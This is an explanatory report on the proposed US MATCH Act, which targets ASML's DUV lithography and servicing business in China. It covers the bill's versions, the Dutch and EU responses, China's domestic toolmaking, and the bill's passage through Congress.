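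ASML could probably replace part of any business it lost in China. *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the company had record sales of €11.7 billion and a profit of almost €5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and that its planned capacity will fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028. Immersion machines will also be in short supply, even though ASML plans to make about 30 percent more of them in 2027.

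Servicing is different, because the machines that need it are already in China. People usually put servicing revenue there at $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year, according to IO+, which reports that up to $9 billion in total Chinese sales could be at risk. The loss would be large but would not threaten ASML's survival, at least while the AI boom lasts. Wennink and Fouquet have mostly avoided claiming otherwise. In January 2023 Wennink said that governments' drive for their own chip industries was, on balance, positive for ASML, though he called this view "a bit selfish".

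### Do controls speed up Chinese toolmaking?

Wennink made an early version of this argument in an interview with Bloomberg on 25 January 2023. He said Chinese chipmakers want to buy foreign machines because they have to compete with global rivals. "If they cannot get those machines, they will develop them themselves," he said, according to The Edge Malaysia, though he added that it would take time.

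Dassen applied the argument to the MATCH Act in October 2026. He told reporters on a call that the law would speed up China's development of competing technology, according to a Reuters report relayed by Zhang (2026) in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*. In Nieuws.nl's slightly different account, he said the law might lead China to illegally copy Western technology faster.

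The reasoning is sound but incomplete. A chipmaker has little reason to risk its production on an unproven Chinese machine while it can buy from ASML. Once it can't, it has to order the Chinese machine and help its maker fix the faults.

China now has such machines. Shanghai Aishengna, a state-backed company, aims to build about five immersion DUV systems in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026). DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that the company had delivered the first five for testing in chip factories by the end of July. Only a month earlier, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had expected commercial-scale production in the mid-2030s. ASML's shares fell more than 7 percent in a day, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026).

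However, five machines are not commercial scale, so the forecast may still be right. China imported 95 DUV systems in 2025, nearly five times Aishengna's target for 2027. Machines that can reliably make 7 nm chips are even harder to build, and *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) gives 2038 as the date for the first viable one. Chinese suppliers also have less than 1 percent of the market for the light-sensitive coating (resist) that immersion lithography needs.

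The timing suggests that export controls may have caused the effort, but none of this proves it. Aishengna was founded in August 2023, five months after the Dutch government announced its immersion controls. It started with registered capital of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion), according to *China's DUV shock* (Li, 2026).

But Aishengna took over teams from older companies, including Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, which dates from 2002. Chinese attempts to obtain ASML's technology also predate the loss of the EUV licence in 2019. The work continued in 2025 while Chinese chipmakers were importing DUV machines in large numbers, so access to foreign machines did not stop it. Controls probably gave an existing national project more money, urgency and willing customers, but no public evidence shows by how many years they sped it up.

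Even if Dassen is right, the controls could still achieve their purpose. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, wrote in April 2026 that the EUV halt had set China back at least seven years (House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Urges US Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes*). That figure comes from an advocate of stricter controls, but Fouquet himself said in September 2024 that existing restrictions were slowing Chinese chipmaking. Controls can slow China's chip production now and still lead it to develop its own machines sooner. A US government worried about AI over the next few years might accept that trade-off. ASML has much more reason to reject it, because it would face the new competitor for decades.

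Moolenaar counters ASML by arguing that selling to China also creates competitors. He told the newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* that Beijing would "inevitably" use the machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market. Chinese factories are thought to have more than 300 of ASML's DUV machines, and each one the company keeps running helps them make chips and train engineers.

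If China intends to replace ASML whatever happens, continued sales will bring the company revenue for some years but won't preserve its market there. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 fits this view somewhat better than the idea that sales keep China dependent. Whether to end servicing is harder to judge. Ending it would probably reduce Chinese output sooner than a ban on new machines, but critics of the MATCH Act warn that Chinese engineers might respond by taking the machines apart, modifying them and copying them.

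## Why did the MATCH Act bring open Dutch opposition?

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would give allied governments a deadline to match US controls on chipmaking equipment. If a government missed it, the US Commerce Department would have to control that country's exports itself. Dutch ministers had discussed earlier American requests in confidence and presented the results as national decisions. They could hardly do the same with a demand published in a congressional bill that set a deadline and a penalty.

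Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives on 2 April 2026 with five other Republicans and five Democrats. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, introduced a Senate version on 13 April, and his co-sponsors included the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer.

### What the bill would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), the bill as Baumgartner introduced it, sets out four steps:

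1. Within 60 days, US officials list the equipment and factories that the controls will cover.
2. From the first day, they ask every allied country that makes such equipment to adopt the same controls.
3. By day 150, they either certify to Congress that all those countries have done so or name the ones that have not.
4. For the countries they name, they must issue regulations that bring the equipment under US jurisdiction.

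Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was already taking verifiable steps.

Some of the bill's controls depend on the equipment. Sending a covered machine to any Chinese-owned factory in China would require a licence, which officials would refuse. Other controls depend on the customer, and would stop almost anything with American content or technology from going to a listed factory, including spare parts. The bill exempts existing foreign-owned factories in China, such as Samsung's memory plant in Xi'an.

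The bill covers certain etching and deposition tools and all immersion DUV machines, "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". Differences in overlay of less than a nanometre would no longer decide which government licenses the NXT:1980i. The countries of concern include Russia, Iran and North Korea as well as China.

The bill applies to anything that "is or can be made subject to" the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), including a machine with any controlled US content. It does not mention the Netherlands or ASML, but Commerce can already claim jurisdiction over most of ASML's machines, though it has chosen to exempt 33 countries. The bill would remove much of that choice, as the Tom's Hardware headline *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* suggests.

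Suppose the Chinese chipmaker SMIC orders a 1980i for a factory that makes 28 nm chips for cars. Today Dutch officials consider the export licence application and may approve it. Under the bill as introduced, they would have to refuse, because the bill covers the machine and every SMIC factory, whatever the factory makes. If the Netherlands kept a policy that allowed such sales, the US government would have to prohibit them.

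### From a servicing ban to a licence requirement

Baumgartner soon proposed a milder version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) was closer to the original bill.

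| | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | House substitute, April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days |
| Licences to export covered machines | Policy of denial | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Licences for servicing | Policy of denial | Policy of denial | No clear policy |
| Expiry | After five years | None | After five years |

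The substitute no longer names immersion machines, but it still appears to cover all of them, because it refers to their entries on the US control list and removes what seems to be the overlay condition from one.

The softer rule on servicing may help ASML less than it appears to. The bill defines servicing as work such as repair, calibration, software updates and remote advice. But a spare part sent from Veldhoven is also an export, and if the Netherlands had not aligned, Commerce would still have to prohibit exports of any item with US content to a listed factory. On a literal reading, ASML's engineers could get a licence to visit SMIC but would have no legal way to send a replacement part.

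The standard for granting servicing licences is also unclear. Each year US officials would have to certify that applications "are reviewed under the same standard". This could mean that the United States and its allies must apply a common standard, or that servicing falls under the presumption of denial in the preceding clause. The first reading seems more natural, since the drafters stated the presumption explicitly elsewhere.

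Under both House texts, Commerce must also require a licence for servicing at all listed factories if any supplier country fails to align. Even if the Netherlands matched every US control, ASML might still need American permission to service SMIC's machines because South Korea, for example, had not. Officials could then lift the requirement for Dutch machines, but they would not have to. The Senate bill avoids this problem by assessing each country separately. It also calls for positive incentives and requires officials to certify that they have exhausted diplomacy before they act.

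In June Baumgartner proposed adding the 240-day version to the House's annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would let officials keep their certifications to Congress confidential. An ally could then align its export controls with US rules without announcing it, much as the governments kept the terms of their 2023 understanding secret.

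### The sponsors' case

Supporters of the bill argue that American toolmakers already face stricter rules than their Dutch and Japanese competitors. An American company needs a US licence to service equipment at an advanced Chinese chip factory, while ASML can send Dutch engineers and needs Dutch permission only for controlled parts, software and technology. FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), an endorsement by a Washington advocacy group, calls this difference the "allied gap" and says that China also gets around existing controls through front companies.

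The gap in US controls is in equipment that allied companies make themselves. Some supporters of the act describe it inaccurately. The Vandenberg Coalition's *Primer* (2026), for example, says that US controls do not stop allies from buying American chipmaking technology and reselling it to China, but goods of US origin stay under the EAR wherever they go.

The demand for equal rules is reasonable for etching and deposition, where American companies compete directly with Japan's Tokyo Electron. The case is weaker for lithography, because no American company makes immersion machines. American toolmakers would lose no direct sales from a ban on selling them, though Chinese factories without new lithography machines would presumably buy fewer American etching tools too. The House substitute also bars Commerce from granting an extension in a way that would harm US companies' technological lead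 over allied ones. That clause protects American industry rather than security, and it supports the complaint by ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, that the campaign has become economically motivated.

The security argument is better. Despite controls on American tools, Huawei still makes AI chips with the help of immersion machines that ASML can maintain. Dean Ball told the House that machines sold for older chips also end up on more advanced production lines. If he is right, judging each sale by its stated purpose will not work well.

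Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, went further: "Without these tools, China can’t make their own chips" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026). This overstates the case even for advanced chips, given the machines Chinese factories already have. But a ban on sales and parts would probably still hurt Chinese chipmaking, because Chinese toolmakers cannot yet replace ASML in large-scale production.

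### Sjoerdsma's answer

Michiel Hoogeveen, an MP for the right-wing party JA21, asked the Dutch foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, about the MATCH Act. As an MP in December 2022, Sjoerdsma had himself asked one of his predecessors, Liesje Schreinemacher, whether the Netherlands had agreed to restrict exports. His reply to Hoogeveen, dated 12 May, is in Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma's *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (2026).

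Sjoerdsma wrote that the cabinet opposed the bill's extraterritorial effect because each country is responsible for its own export-control law. The government had raised its objections with the US administration and members of Congress. The prime minister, the foreign minister and Sjoerdsma had repeated them during the Dutch king and queen's visit to the United States. Sjoerdsma also warned that such broad measures could significantly reduce Dutch chip companies' revenue and weaken their market position.

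He did not dispute the American concern about China. He wrote that the Netherlands shared its partners' worries about uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology and had introduced its own controls for that reason. He called the Dutch approach "surgical". In June 2026 the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, a US-led pact on chip supply chains, while continuing to lobby against the bill. Ministers evidently objected more to Congress setting Dutch policy than to working with the United States on chips.

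Sjoerdsma based his legal argument on three principles he derived from the EU Dual-Use Regulation: Dutch policy is country-neutral, officials judge each application on its merits, and export control is not an export ban. A country-wide presumption of denial conflicts with all three. It singles out China and largely decides applications before officials have assessed them.

However, the Netherlands could avoid the formal conflict. The bill would accept other licensing policies "having the same practical effect", so the Dutch parliament would not have to pass a law that named China. Officials could keep reviewing applications one by one and refuse nearly all of those for Chinese factories. EU law also treats destinations differently, since its general authorisations let companies send many dual-use goods to close partners, including the United States and Japan, without an individual licence.

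The practical conflict would remain under the House substitute, which would require American officials to reimpose US controls if they judged that an ally had weakened its own, including through its "licensing administration policies or practices". Dutch officials would still sign each licensing decision, while American officials monitored whether they were refusing enough applications.

Sjoerdsma (2026) largely repeated this position in a second set of answers on 15 June. MPs had asked him twice whether a servicing ban could force ASML to break its contracts, and he did not answer directly either time. In both replies, he also said the servicing proposal carried a presumption of denial, although the House substitute does not clearly include one. He may have had the Senate bill in mind, or his officials may have read the "same standard" clause strictly.

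Sjoerdsma was much more open about American pressure than his predecessor Reinette Klever, who had cited confidentiality when MPs asked about it in 2024. The bill explains much of this new openness. Dutch ministers could negotiate privately with a US administration, as they did in 2023, and keep some control over the scope and timing of new measures. Congress was now proposing to set both by law, and private talks would not sway several hundred legislators. The bill also covered all immersion machines and their servicing, the areas where Dutch ministers had conceded least.

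### Parliament joins in

Stanciuc reported that by November the Dutch government was calling the bill's reach unacceptable. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) describes this as a formal rejection on grounds of sovereignty and economic risk.

The Dutch parliament debated the bill on 26 November, and a motion followed. The Hague Insider's *Netherlands draws red line over US MATCH Act* (2026) called the government's position one of its strongest warnings yet to Washington and reported that parliament had rallied behind ASML. MPs then wrote to the US Congress, arguing that the United States risked undermining the technological advantage it wanted to protect, according to the same outlet's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

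That argument is more likely than Sjoerdsma's to persuade American legislators, who have little reason to put Dutch sovereignty ahead of US security. It resembles Roger Dassen's claim that the law would speed up Chinese toolmaking, and the same evidence limits it.

The Hague Insider reported in early December that Prime Minister Rob Jetten had called the proposed restrictions "extremely unwise" when he appeared with President Emmanuel Macron in Paris. Jetten was also seeking wider European support. Trade ministers from other EU countries had backed the Dutch position on 30 November, but they risked little by doing so because it did not commit them to a trade dispute with the United States.

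### Could the EU protect ASML?

In June, MPs asked Sjoerdsma whether Dutch or European law could shield companies from the bill. He replied that EU law offered several ways to soften the effects of other countries' extraterritorial rules, but he would not speculate about using any of them against a bill that might still change or fail.

The Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, applies when a country uses or threatens trade measures to interfere in a policy choice that belongs to the EU or a member state. The European Commission investigates, and the national governments decide by qualified majority whether coercion occurred. That normally takes 15 of the 27 countries, representing 65 percent of the EU's population. If talks then fail, the Commission can respond with measures such as tariffs or limits on access to public contracts.

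Klever saw no cause to use the instrument in December 2024. The MATCH Act would make a stronger case for using it, because the bill states which policy an ally must adopt, by when, and what will happen otherwise. But the regulation also requires the EU to consider whether the other country has a legitimate, internationally recognised concern and has tried in good faith to settle the matter. US officials could point out that the Netherlands shares their concern and that the bill provides for months of diplomacy first.

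Even if the EU found coercion, ASML would still have to obey the US rules. Retaliation could only make those rules more costly for the United States, and it might also hurt ASML, which depends on American suppliers.

The Blocking Statute, a 1996 regulation against US sanctions on countries such as Cuba and Iran, applies more directly to companies. It forbids EU companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex and lets them sue for losses those laws cause. The Commission would first have to add the MATCH Act to the annex, as it did with renewed US sanctions on Iran in 2018. ASML would then break EU law by complying with the act, unless the Commission gave it permission, and would break US law by refusing. After 2018, many large European companies left Iran despite the statute because they could not risk losing access to the American market.

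ASML has even more to lose in the United States, where it has staff, factories, suppliers and customers. The House substitute would require the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security to write to the chief executives of allied toolmakers explaining their obligations and the penalties. Those penalties include up to 20 years in prison for individuals who wilfully break US export-control law.

Neither EU law could guarantee ASML's supply of the American parts in its machines. The substitute would let Commerce act indirectly by restricting what foreign companies may do with essential components. It also directs officials to consider deep ultraviolet light sources, which ASML's subsidiary Cymer develops in San Diego. If officials stopped Cymer from supplying light sources for machines bound for China, they would be controlling exports from California, and the EU could not order Cymer to deliver.

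### China's rules against compliance

ASML could also face punishment in China for complying. The Chinese government has issued a decree against what it considers unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction by other states. Sjoerdsma told MPs that the decree allows countermeasures, which may also apply outside China. The Chinese authorities have also announced a list of foreign organisations and people that help other states exercise such jurisdiction. Sjoerdsma would not speculate about the consequences for Dutch companies.

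The decree gives ASML a reason to prefer a Dutch restriction to an American one. If the company stopped servicing machines because of a US regulation, it would be carrying out the kind of law the decree targets, whereas under a Dutch regulation it would be obeying its own government. China might retaliate anyway, but it would have weaker legal grounds. If the MATCH Act passes, the Dutch government will therefore have a practical reason to align with the United States before the deadline, despite its objections to the bill.

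### Progress through Congress

By mid-July 2026, Senate negotiators had put the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips into a package of changes to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, and the Chip Security Act would make companies track their chips abroad (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). The Chinese government condemned the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026).

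Sponsors often attach measures to the defence bill because Congress passes one every year. The House approved its own version of the bill by only 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). American Compass and two other conservative groups urged House leaders to accept the Senate's export-control provisions, including what they called a stronger version of the MATCH Act. If Congress adopts that version of the Act, the ban on servicing could return.

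Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support for the three bills on 3 December, according to Politico news relayed in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). He was the last lawmaker who had to agree, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which cites a Bloomberg report that the defence bill's text could appear within days.

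The MATCH Act was still not law on 7 December, when IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported that Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican behind the AI Overwatch Act, was urging the Senate to pass the defence bill without delay. Banks named Ricketts among the senators whose export-control legislation was "baked into that bill". If the president signed the bill on 20 December, the Netherlands would have until 19 May 2027 to align under the 150-day version, or until 17 August under the 240-day one.
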